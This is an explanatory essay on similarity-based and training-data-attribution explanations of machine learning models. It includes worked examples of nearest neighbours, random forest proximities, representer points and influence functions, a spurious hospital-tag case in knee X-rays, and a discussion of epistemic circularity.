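# The circularity of explaining a model using the model's own notion of similarity

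## What does it mean to explain a model by what it finds similar?

A similarity-based explanation accounts for a model's output by pointing to other items that the model treats as similar to the input. For example, a program that labels a tumour image "malignant" might show a doctor three earlier images of malignant tumours that it places close to the new one. Researchers have proposed explanations of this kind since the late 1990s, partly because people also argue from cases. But the model learned its measure of similarity in the same training, and from the same data, that produced its mistakes. An overseer, meaning the person or system that uses an explanation to judge whether to trust a model, may therefore be given one of those mistakes as a reason for the output.

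### From an image to a point in space

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for photographs. Developers collect a training set, which is a large number of inputs with the correct class (the label) attached, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs match the labels as often as possible. Nobody writes the classifier's rules by hand. Image classifiers are usually neural networks, which work in layers. The first layer computes a list of numbers from the brightness of every pixel, the second computes another list from the first, and so on until the last layer produces a score for each class. The numbers computed between the pixels and the scores are the network's activations.

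An image's representation, or embedding, at one layer of a model is the list of that layer's activations for the image. The layer chosen is often the last before the output. A list of two numbers fixes a point on a sheet of paper, and a list of three fixes a point in a room. Longer lists are impossible to picture, but the arithmetic is the same. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) used a standard network that turns a photograph of a face into 2,048 numbers, so each face is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

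Once images are points, we can measure how close two of them are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Between (1, 2) and (4, 6), the differences are 3 and 4, so the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25 and the distance is 5. Squared distance gives the same closest point, so we can leave out the root when looking for it. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin and ignores length. Its formula is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), where a·b is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖a‖ is the distance of a from the origin. It is 1 for two points in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. For (1, 2) and (4, 6), it is about 0.99, although the points are 5 apart. An item's nearest neighbour is the item in a collection that scores best on the chosen measure.

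Training makes these distances meaningful. The last layer does little more than a weighted sum, so the layers before it have to bring inputs with the same training label close together.

### Explanation by example

A similarity-based explanation has the form "the model classed this image as a cat because similar images in its training data were cats." *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) defines this formally. Given a trained model f and a new input x, let ŷ = f(x) be the model's prediction. A relevance metric R scores the pair (x, ŷ) against every training example (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the user sees the training example with the highest score. The explanation has the same form whether R is a distance between representations, a cosine, or something built from gradients or from the leaves of a forest of decision trees.

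The pair on the left contains ŷ, the class the model predicted, because the correct class of a new input isn't known yet. *NObSP* (2026), a recent method that retrieves training samples whose "contribution vectors" point in the same direction as the new input's, also computes those vectors for the predicted class. Hanawa and colleagues make agreement with the prediction a minimal requirement. Their "identical class test" requires the nearest training example to have the same label as the prediction, because "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" sounds like nonsense and might make users distrust a model that is right. The test is sensible in that case, but when the model is wrong, the nearest example passes only if it shares the wrong label.

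In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) trace the idea to two groups working at about the same time. Caruana and colleagues (1999) had a network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. They proposed showing the doctor the training patients whose hidden-layer activations were closest, by Euclidean distance, to the new patient's. They reported no detailed results or user trials. Shin and Park (1999) instead compared the network's inputs, weighting each one by how much the prediction changed when they set it to zero. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results, read 90 papers in full, and found fewer than five that adequately tested whether the cases helped anybody understand a model.

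Later writers mostly follow Caruana. The reason, according to *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), is that distance between raw inputs describes the data and reveals little about the model, whereas distance between activations depends on the model. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) classified the method as "explanation by example" and compared it to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. Lipton also classed it as post-hoc, meaning that it may convey something useful about a trained model without explaining how the model works.

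That qualification matters because the pattern may not justify the word "because". *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation* (Dodge, 2022) objects that the pattern is sound only for a model that predicts by looking up its nearest neighbours, or for something close to one. A neural network does not consult its training images when it classifies a new one, so Dodge holds that the neighbours describe the decision without justifying it. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2020) had offered a partial defence, arguing that the neighbours can stand in for the real model because most learning methods are more likely to put two similar objects in the same class than in different ones. This defence is strongest for representations near the output. The network computes its scores from them, so two images with nearly identical representations must get nearly the same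 scores. In this weaker sense, the network gives the new image nearly the same scores as its neighbours because it represents them almost alike. The neighbours do not show whether it should represent them alike.

### The hospital tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis in X-rays. The engineer does not know that the network relies on a tag that a hospital has put on the images. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Adebayo and colleagues note that only someone with knowledge of the field can say that a signal is spurious. Training does not distinguish between a tag that predicts arthritis and a worn joint that predicts it equally well.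 Knee X-rays seem to contain many spurious signals. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* recounts how Hill and colleagues trained a network on knee X-rays to predict, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans.

A version of the engineer's network small enough to work through by hand represents each image with two numbers, (3t, d). Here t is 1 if the image carries the tag and 0 if it does not, and d measures real signs of disease on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the output layer adds the two numbers and reports arthritis when the sum exceeds 2. A tagged image then always scores at least 3 and an untagged one at most 1, so the tag decides every case. Suppose also that all the arthritic patients in the training set had the tag and none of the healthy ones did, which is how a network could come to rely on it. A tagged arthritic patient at (3, 0.9) and an untagged healthy one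 at (0, 0.1) will represent the two groups.

Now a healthy patient arrives from the hospital that uses tags, with t = 1 and d = 0.1. The representation is (3, 0.1), the sum is 3.1, and the network reports arthritis. To explain this, the method measures two squared distances:

- to the tagged arthritic patient, (3 − 3)² + (0.1 − 0.9)² = 0.64;
- to the untagged healthy patient, (3 − 0)² + (0.1 − 0.1)² = 9.

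The explanation offers the arthritic patient as the similar case. Cosine similarity gives the same answer, about 0.97 against 0.03. Yet in everything that bears on arthritis the new patient matches the healthy one exactly. The reverse error works the same way:

| New patient | Representation | Network's output | Squared distance to tagged arthritic patient | Squared distance to untagged healthy patient | Case shown |
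|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, tagged | (3, 0.1) | arthritis (wrong) | 0.64 | 9 | arthritic |
| Arthritic, untagged | (0, 0.9) | healthy (wrong) | 9 | 0.64 | healthy |

Both explanations pass the identical class test. The medically apt neighbour would fail it in both rows.

The weight of 3 causes the problem. If we replace it with a general weight w, the squared distance from the tagged healthy patient to the untagged healthy one becomes w², while the squared distance to the arthritic one stays at 0.64. The untagged healthy patient is therefore the nearest neighbour when w is below 0.8, and the arthritic one is when w is above it. Training set this weight, which both produces the wrong diagnosis and selects the case that supports it.

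Real networks show something like this imbalance. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and from the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% were. On the pooled images, ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 0.5.) A network trained on both hospitals' images reached 0.931 on new images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two, helped by a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Zech and colleagues also found that hospital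 accounted for more of the variation in the network's features than pneumonia did. This is the situation of 3t and d, although a real representation has no coordinate labelled "tag".

### A repeated error or an exposed one

The overseer of the arthritis network sees two X-rays and the word "arthritis", not (3, 0.1) and (3, 0.9). If they assume the network found the same disease in both knees, they will become more confident in a wrong diagnosis because of evidence that the error itself selected. But they might also notice that one joint is healthy and the other worn, ask what the images have in common, and find the tag in the corner of both. They would then have found the flaw because the explanation used the model's own measure of similarity. A radiologist's measure would have returned the untagged healthy patient, and the tag would have gone unnoticed, though the mismatch between that patient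 and the diagnosis might have raised a question of its own.

Keane and Kenny show a case where the neighbours do seem to reveal the error. A network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0, and its nearest neighbours were training images labelled "0" that look like a 6, so anyone can see what went wrong. A token in an X-ray is harder to spot, and the overseer has to guess which shared feature matters to the model. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model relies on the shape. Some flaws may not be visible in the neighbours at all. In the hospital study, most regions of an X-ray indicated its origin even without the token, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that the geometry of a representation may not make spurious correlations evident.

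An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if a person finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on separating the two, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. Lipton had the same worry about methods that end up optimised for "misleading but plausible explanations".

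The arthritis case is more awkward than the judge's. The neighbour is faithful, at least in the sense that the network represents the two patients almost alike and gives them the same output for that reason. It is also plausible, since another patient with arthritis seems a fair reason to diagnose arthritis. The overseer is wrong about why the network represents the two alike, but the explanation never gave a reason. Making the method more faithful would not help, and neither would asking people whether they find the example convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that human judgement of an explanation measures only plausibility, because a person who could check it against the model's workings would not have needed it.

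When does an explanation based on a model's own notion of similarity let an overseer discover that the model is wrong, and when does it only repeat the error? For the arthritis network, that depends on whether someone looks at the corner of the X-ray.

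## How is similarity measured inside a model?

The arthritis network represented each patient with two numbers, so there was little to compare. A real model has thousands of activations at each of many layers, and two inputs can be close at one layer and far apart at the next. Two inputs can also have similar representations but push the model's parameters in opposite directions during training. The measure of similarity therefore affects both which training case an overseer sees and what that case's score means.

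### Distance between representations

The most direct method is still the one Caruana and colleagues proposed, which is to search for the training cases whose activations in the network are closest to the input's. In *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) show the k training images with the highest cosine similarity to the input at a chosen layer, and take the most common label among them as a separate prediction.

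The similarity score measures only how close two images are at a given layer. Dong and colleagues tried all 20 convolutional layers of a standard image network, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For a photograph of a blue car on a white background, the early layers returned images with the same colours and textures but little common structure. The middle layers returned cars with similar hoods, headlights and tires. At the deepest layers, some of the neighbours looked quite unlike the car, though they still had wheels and the general form of a land vehicle.

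The accuracy of the neighbours' vote also depends on the layer. On CIFAR-10, the vote was about as accurate as the network at layers 16 and 19, but much less accurate at layer 15, where images from several other classes appeared among the neighbours. The value of k mattered far less. On handwritten digits, the vote was more accurate than the network at almost every layer. Dong and colleagues present this as an advantage because the explanation does not reduce accuracy. But a vote that is more accurate than the network must sometimes disagree with it, and in those cases the neighbours explain the vote rather than the network's prediction.

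*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Qian and colleagues, 2021) introduces SimplEx, a method that explains a new case with a mixture of examples instead of a list. The user freely chooses a corpus of reference cases, such as patients a doctor remembers. SimplEx then finds non-negative weights, adding up to 1, that bring the weighted average of the corpus representations as close as possible to the new case's representation. If the output layer is linear, the same weighted average of the corpus cases' class scores approximates the new case's scores. The remaining distance between the representations, called the residual, measures how good the approximation is.

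We can try this on the healthy patient with the hospital tag, at (3, 0.1). The corpus contains the tagged arthritic patient at (3, 0.9) and the untagged healthy patient at (0, 0.1). The best mixture is 93% arthritic patient and 7% healthy patient, with a residual of 0.77, nearly all of it in the disease coordinate. The mixture repeats the network's mistake, but the residual suggests that neither patient is a good match.

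### Leaves of a random forest

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and ends at a leaf, which holds the training cases that had the same results. A random forest combines hundreds of trees. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training set, drawn with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others are missing. The statistician Leo Breiman defined the proximity of two cases as the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. This similarity is learned because training picks the tests that best separate the labels.

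If proximity captured what the forest has learned, we could recover the forest's predictions by averaging the training labels with the proximities as weights. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (Rhodes, Cutler and Moon, 2022) reports that Breiman's measure fails this test. The measure includes trees trained on the cases it compares, which exaggerates the separation between classes. A classification tree usually keeps splitting until each leaf contains one class, so it puts two training cases with different labels in different leaves. A later variant counts only trees trained on neither case, but it does not recover the forest's predictions either.

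Rhodes and colleagues replaced both with a measure called RF-GAP. For case i, it considers only the trees that did not train on i. In each of those trees, every training case in i's leaf receives an equal share of one vote, and the proximity is the average share:

p(i, j) = (1/|Sᵢ|) × Σ cⱼ(t) / |Mᵢ(t)|

Sᵢ is the set of trees that were not trained on i, and the sum runs over the trees in Sᵢ that place j in the same leaf as i. Mᵢ(t) is the group of training cases in that leaf, counting repeats, and cⱼ(t) is the number of times j appears in tree t's sample. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) includes the count for repeats in its version of the formula.

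For example, a forest of three trees might predict how many days a new patient will spend in hospital. The new patient shares a leaf only with training patients A and B in the first tree, A and C in the second, and A (twice), C and D in the third.

| Training patient | Days in hospital | Breiman's proximity | RF-GAP proximity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3/3 | (1/2 + 1/2 + 2/4) / 3 = 0.50 |
| B | 4 | 1/3 | (1/2) / 3 = 0.17 |
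| C | 6 | 2/3 | (1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.25 |
| D | 8 | 1/3 | (1/4) / 3 = 0.08 |

The trees predict 3, 4 and 4.5 days, the averages of their leaves, so the forest predicts the mean of these, 3.83 days. Weighting the four stays by RF-GAP also gives 3.83. Weighting them by Breiman's proximities, scaled to add up to 1, gives 4.29.

Rhodes and colleagues prove that the match is exact in general, for both numerical predictions and majority votes. According to *Quantile Regression using Random Forest Proximities* (2024), no other weights recover the forest's predictions exactly. A forest predicts by averaging the training cases in its leaves, so it largely escapes Dodge's objection that neighbours justify a prediction only if the model predicts by something like looking them up.

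### A neural network's output as a sum over its training set

Some models other than forests also have outputs of this form. In a kernel method, the output for an input x is Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where k is a fixed measure of similarity (the kernel) and αᵢ is a weight for training example i. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) showed that a similar formula can hold for the last layer of a neural network, even though neural networks are not kernel methods.

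The derivation starts with how the last layer learns. Let h be an input's representation just before the output. The last layer multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get one score per class, s = Wh. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(s_c) / Σₖ exp(sₖ). The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is −log of the probability given to the correct class. Written out, it is the log of Σₖ exp(sₖ) minus the correct class's score. Its derivative with respect to the score s_c is p_c − y_c, where y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In other words, p − y is the network's error on that example. Each weight W_cj multiplies hⱼ on its way into s_c, so its derivative is (p_c − y_c)hⱼ. The gradient, meaning the table of all these derivatives, is

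∂L/∂W = (p − y)hᵀ.

Yeh and colleagues add a common ingredient, a penalty λ‖W‖² that discourages large weights. When training has fully settled, the average gradient over the n training examples and the gradient of the penalty cancel:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)hᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W and multiplying by the new input's representation h gives

s = Σ [(yᵢ − pᵢ) / (2λn)] × (hᵢ·h).

Each training example's contribution to a class's score is its error times the similarity between its representation and the new example's. A negative contribution lowers the score. In one case, a network mistook an antelope for a deer. Many of the training images that most lowered the antelope score showed antelopes beside other animals and were labeled as the other animal.

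The formula is exact only if training reaches that settled point with high precision, which it seldom does. For a finished network, Yeh and colleagues therefore refit the last layer, with the penalty, to match the network's original outputs. On a CIFAR-10 network this took less than a minute, and the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. But because the refit targets the original network's outputs instead of the labels, an example's weight now reflects the gap between the original network and its copy on that example. The example weights are also not unique, because a training set usually has more examples than a representation has dimensions, so many sets of weights produce the same W.

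### Pushes on the parameters

Gradient methods compare what two examples would do to the model in training. They belong to training data attribution, which scores training examples by how much they contributed to an output or behaviour. Let g(z) be the gradient of the loss on example z, with one number for each parameter. A training step on z subtracts ηg(z) from the parameters, where η is a small step size. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on another example x by

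−η g(x)·g(z).

A step on z would have helped the model with x if the dot product is positive, and hurt it if the dot product is negative. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up η g(x)·g(z) over several copies of the model saved at different stages of training.

Gradient cosine divides the dot product of two gradients by the product of their lengths. This can change the ranking considerably, because examples that the model fits badly have long gradients. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) found in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* that without this correction, training examples with a high loss tended to dominate the ranking whatever the test sentence was.

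Influence functions estimate something more ambitious: how the loss on x would change if developers left z out and trained to the end again. Koh and Liang brought them from statistics to deep learning in 2017. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. With a single parameter, the trained model sits at the bottom of a valley, and removing z is like a small push. The bottom moves by the size of the push divided by the curvature, so it moves a tenth of the push if the curvature is 10, and ten times the push if it is 0.1. The inverse Hessian does this division in all directions at once. Replacing H with the identity matrix assumes equal curvature in every direction and gives back the gradient dot product.

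Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that neural networks usually violate the formula's assumptions. The formula requires a true minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers rarely train to a minimum, and many directions are flat or curve downwards. The Hessian is also enormous. Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing it for BERT, a small language model by current standards, would take about 12 petabytes. In practice, everyone uses approximations. K-FAC, for example, splits the Hessian into small factors for each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how TRAK treats the trained network as approximately linear, compresses the gradients with random projections, and averages the results over a few models.

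### Where the families meet

Gradient similarity looks very different from distance between representations. For the output layer, however, one contains the other. Two examples have output-layer gradients (p − y)hᵀ and (p′ − y′)h′ᵀ, and the dot product of the two is

Σ_c Σⱼ (p_c − y_c) hⱼ (p′_c − y′_c) h′ⱼ = [(p − y)·(p′ − y′)] × [h·h′].

The result is agreement in error times similarity of representations.

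For example, the arthritis network's threshold of 2 can be turned into a softmax by using the sum of the two coordinates as the arthritis score and giving the healthy class a fixed score of 2. The tagged healthy patient at (3, 0.1) then has scores of 3.1 and 2, so the network assigns a 0.75 probability of arthritis. That probability is 0.87 for the tagged arthritic patient and 0.13 for the untagged healthy one.

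An overseer who wants an explanation of the output uses the predicted class, arthritis, as the new patient's label. The errors, with arthritis listed first, are:

- new patient: (0.75 − 1, 0.25 − 0) = (−0.25, 0.25);
- tagged arthritic patient: (0.87 − 1, 0.13 − 0) = (−0.13, 0.13);
- untagged healthy patient: (0.13 − 0, 0.87 − 1) = (0.13, −0.13).

For the arthritic patient, agreement in error is 0.065 and the dot product of the representations is 3 × 3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 9.09, so the gradient similarity is 0.065 × 9.09 ≈ 0.59. For the healthy patient, it is −0.065 × 0.01 ≈ −0.0007. Gradient similarity is therefore higher for the arthritic patient, the same misleading case that was closest by distance.

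The score depends on the new patient's label, though. If the overseer knows that the new patient is healthy, the patient's error becomes (0.75, −0.75), and the arthritic patient's score changes from 0.59 to −1.77. The training case that seemed to support the diagnosis now counts as the one that harmed it most. Distance between representations does not use the new patient's label, so it is the same in both cases.

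Under this formula, a training example that the model already fits almost perfectly scores close to zero, however similar it is, because its error is close to zero. Badly fitted examples therefore dominate the raw dot product. Using cosine instead removes this effect. With two classes, every error is a multiple of (1, −1), so the cosine between two errors is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. Gradient cosine at the output layer is then the cosine between representations, with a minus sign for training examples of the other class.

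The decomposition by Yeh and colleagues multiplies the training example's error by h·h′ but leaves out the error on the new input. K-FAC keeps both the errors and the representations, but reweights them by how much each direction varies in the training data. Each other fully connected layer adds a product of the same form, with the activations entering it in place of h and the error signal passed back to it in place of p − y. A gradient over the whole network therefore mixes similarities from many layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) counts this as an advantage of influence functions, because the decomposition by Yeh and colleagues depends only on the final representation.

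### Which scores add up to the prediction

The methods differ in whether their scores account for the whole output or only pick out related cases after the fact.

| Method | Score of a training example | What the scores add up to |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Closeness at one layer | Nothing in the network; the neighbours' vote is a separate prediction |
| SimplEx | Weight in the best mixture | The class scores, with an error that depends on the residual |
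| Breiman's proximity | Share of trees with a common leaf | A prediction that can differ from the forest's |
| RF-GAP | Average share of a leaf | The forest's prediction, exactly |
| Yeh and colleagues' decomposition | Training error times similarity of representations | The class scores, exactly, if the last layer meets the conditions |
| Gradient dot product, TracIn | Effect of a training step on the loss | An estimated change in the loss |
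| Influence function | Effect of leaving the example out | An estimated change in the loss |

Crabbé and colleagues fairly object that it is unclear how to rebuild a prediction from influence scores. But unlike a list of nearest neighbours, influence scores predict what would happen if the training data had been different. Researchers can check whether these predictions are wrong by removing the examples, retraining the model, and measuring the loss.

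### How well do influence estimates predict retraining?

For years, influence functions did poorly at estimating the effect of leaving an example out of training. Basu, Pope and Feizi called them "fragile" in deep learning in the title of a 2021 paper. In 2022, Bae and colleagues showed that the usual repairs to the Hessian make the formula estimate something other than this effect. *Rescaled Influence Functions* reports that the estimates tend to be too small even for logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, when the model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more.

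The linear datamodeling score is the standard measure of how well a data attribution method works. Researchers remove a random subset of the training data, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test example. They repeat this for many subsets and compute the rank correlation between the recorded losses and those the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets correctly, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

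*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) raised this score greatly by computing the influence exactly. The method fixes everything random about training, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. It gives every training example a weight of 1 and calculates how the final loss would respond to a small change in each weight. To do this, it goes backwards through the training run one step at a time. At each step it reloads the saved state of the model and the examples used there, then applies the chain rule to find how much each example's weight affected the final loss through that step. Adding up these effects over all steps gives the example's influence.

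With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best older method. For Gemma-2B, a language model that Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC becomes less accurate as the removed share grows towards 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes. Each test prediction also needs its own pass through the training run, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce this compute by measuring well-chosen combinations of predictions in a single pass and estimating the individual scores from them.

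*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, November 2026) found a more serious limit in small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, MAGIC's backward calculation overflowed for 44.7% of the scores. Clipping the numbers kept them finite, but the datamodeling scores were only 0.22 and 0.17, close to chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, MAGIC again did well, scoring between 0.86 and 0.99. The plain gradient dot product at a single point in training scored near zero on the same tests. Influence estimates can now predict retraining almost perfectly for short runs and fine-tuning, but they still fail for long training runs from scratch.

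Even an accurate score may hold for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of individual blocks of text had almost no correlation with the old one (0.09 at most). Patterns for whole types of data did carry over. For instance, worked examples were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Deleting all of them left a model that solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that training twice on the same data can yield different models, which traditional methods ignore. An overseer told that a particular document caused an answer should therefore treat this as a claim about one run.

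Adding up individual scores can also miss joint effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, where a behaviour appears only if the model trains on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. If the model trains on all four, removing any single group changes nothing, so each would get a leave-one-out score of zero. Removing groups 1 and 2 together eliminates the behaviour. Leave-one-out scores could miss the influence of near-duplicates in a training set for the same reason.

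A method can predict the loss well and still give top ranks to examples that don't look relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues tested relevance by training language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the questions that only the model trained with those sentences got right, and checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the removed set. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives such as "himself", only 30% did, although a keyword search found them perfectly. For facts, at most 35% did. In models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities, for example Paris without France. Gradient similarity without curvature correction was consistently the weakest method.

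An overseer will often have only the finished model, without the saved states that MAGIC and TracIn need. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution should then measure how sensitive the model is to each training example, and they propose measuring this by training the model further. Measuring sensitivity answers a narrower question than which examples made the model what it is.

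### Do the families agree?

Gradient similarity contains similarity of representations, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between gradient-based and representation-based rankings of training examples in BERT. They also found that using the Hessian hardly changed the ranking, so the gradient methods mostly agreed with one another.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, ran a much larger comparison, testing 12 methods in four families: gradients, the model's own internal states, embeddings from separate text models, and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks, and scored 1,000 documents for each of the 35 resulting models.

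One of their tests uses one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. Accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods in the same family. Across families, the only pairs above 0.65 matched word overlap with outside embeddings, so no pairing of gradients with internal states reached that level. The pattern was stable across models, but on general instruction data, two methods from the same family, the influence function and one version of gradient similarity, reached only 0.56.

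Rank correlations over all the documents were weaker still. Influence functions and gradient similarity had a negligible correlation on average, although each predicted the other's choices between pairs well. Schoenegger and Roth interpret this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking. It seems more likely that the two methods' orders match for some test items and reverse for others, so that the correlations cancel in the average while the accuracy stays high. Their predictor fits a separate weight for each test item, and its only input is one score difference, so it can do little more than keep a method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 0.75 then corresponds to a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.5 in either direction. If so, two methods can use nearly the same information and still differ on whether an example helped or harmed.

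The low agreement between gradients and internal states is consistent with the softmax formula, because the formula covers only the output layer and includes the errors as well as the representations. Schoenegger and Roth adjusted the models through small added matrices (LoRA) and note that results may differ for other sets of parameters.

A model therefore has several notions of similarity, and the training example that is nearest by one may not be especially close by another. In the neighbourhoods that Schoenegger and Roth inspected by hand, word overlap often grouped documents because they repeated the same prompt template. When methods agreed on neighbours for mathematics and code, those neighbours tended to share a format or a way of breaking a problem into steps. Gradients, internal states and outside embeddings sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to statements of the model's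 knowledge cutoff date, although they share no topic.

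## In what sense is the explanation circular?

Whatever measure of similarity a method uses, the overseer sees the new input paired with a training example. The pairing is good evidence that the model treats the two as alike, but much weaker evidence that the model is right to do so. For an overseer who already doubts the model, it may be no evidence that the model is right.

### Describing a decision and justifying it

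Take the healthy patient with the hospital tag again. The network reported arthritis, and the nearest training case was a tagged patient who had the disease. An overseer can use this neighbour to describe what the network did:

1. The two patients have nearly the same representation.
2. The network computes its scores from the representation, and nearly identical representations get nearly identical scores.
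3. Therefore, the network treats the two patients as alike and gives them the same diagnosis.

This argument is not circular, because neither premise assumes that the diagnosis is correct. The overseer can check the first premise by measuring the distance and the second by examining the output layer. The argument has to use the network's own measure of similarity because the conclusion is about the network.

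The conclusion does not imply, however, that the network learned the diagnosis from that particular patient. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, took 500 test images, removed each one's nearest training images, and retrained the network from scratch. On CIFAR-10, removing one neighbour changed the predicted class for 21.2% of the test images, and removing 20 changed it for 19.5%. If the neighbours had produced the predictions, removing more of them should have changed more predictions, so retraining itself probably caused most of the changes. On handwritten digits, at most 1% of the predictions changed, and Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contained enough information for the network to learn the same thing.

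An overseer who wants to know whether the patient really has arthritis needs a different argument:

1. The new patient is similar to the training patient.
2. The training patient has arthritis.
3. Patients who are similar in this way usually have the same diagnosis.
4. Therefore, the new patient probably has arthritis.

The training patient's diagnosis came from a doctor, not the network. The circularity lies in the premise that similar patients share a diagnosis. Because training adjusted the representation to help the output layer predict the labels, "similar" here means roughly "alike in whatever the network uses to predict arthritis". The premise holds for the new patient only if what the network uses is a good guide to arthritis in this case, which is what the overseer was trying to find out.

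The overseer could test this premise independently by taking patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed and counting how often the nearest training case has the same diagnosis. This would be a fair test, but when similarity is measured near the output layer, the neighbours' diagnoses mostly match the network's, so the result would be close to the network's accuracy on those patients. An overseer who knows that the network is right 90% of the time already has that reason to believe the diagnosis, without seeing any neighbour. And if the test patients came from the same hospitals, with the same tags, neither the match rate nor the accuracy would reveal the problem.

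### Epistemic circularity

*Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines an argument of this kind, which tries to show that sense perception is reliable. The simplest version lists many perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and reports that nearly all of them were true. But someone has to use sense perception to check whether there was a goldfinch, even if they check a photograph.

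Alston distinguishes this from logical circularity, where the conclusion appears among the premises. The list of beliefs doesn't include the claim that perception is reliable, but the person making the argument relies on that claim in accepting the list. Alston calls this epistemic circularity. The argument from the neighbour to the diagnosis has the same flaw. None of its premises states that the network is right about this patient, but an overseer with no other evidence has to trust the network to accept that similar patients share a diagnosis.

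The flaw is easier to see in a later example from Jonathan Vogel (2000), described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*. Roxanne, a driver, believes her gas gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When it reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge is right on this occasion. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. The gauge is in fact reliable, and each step seems acceptable, yet she has not tested it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. In Stewart Cohen's version, someone sees a card that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then concludes that their colour vision got it right. *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* notes that many people find this absurdly easy, since it involves no independent test of colour vision.

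Cohen argued in 2002 that a theory makes knowledge too easy if it lets people learn from a source without knowing that the source is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if a theory requires this knowledge, people could still learn from the source and come to know that it is reliable at the same time, by the same circular reasoning. Requiring them to know beforehand that the source is reliable rules this out but threatens to end in scepticism. They could learn that it is reliable only from another source, which they would first have to know is reliable too.

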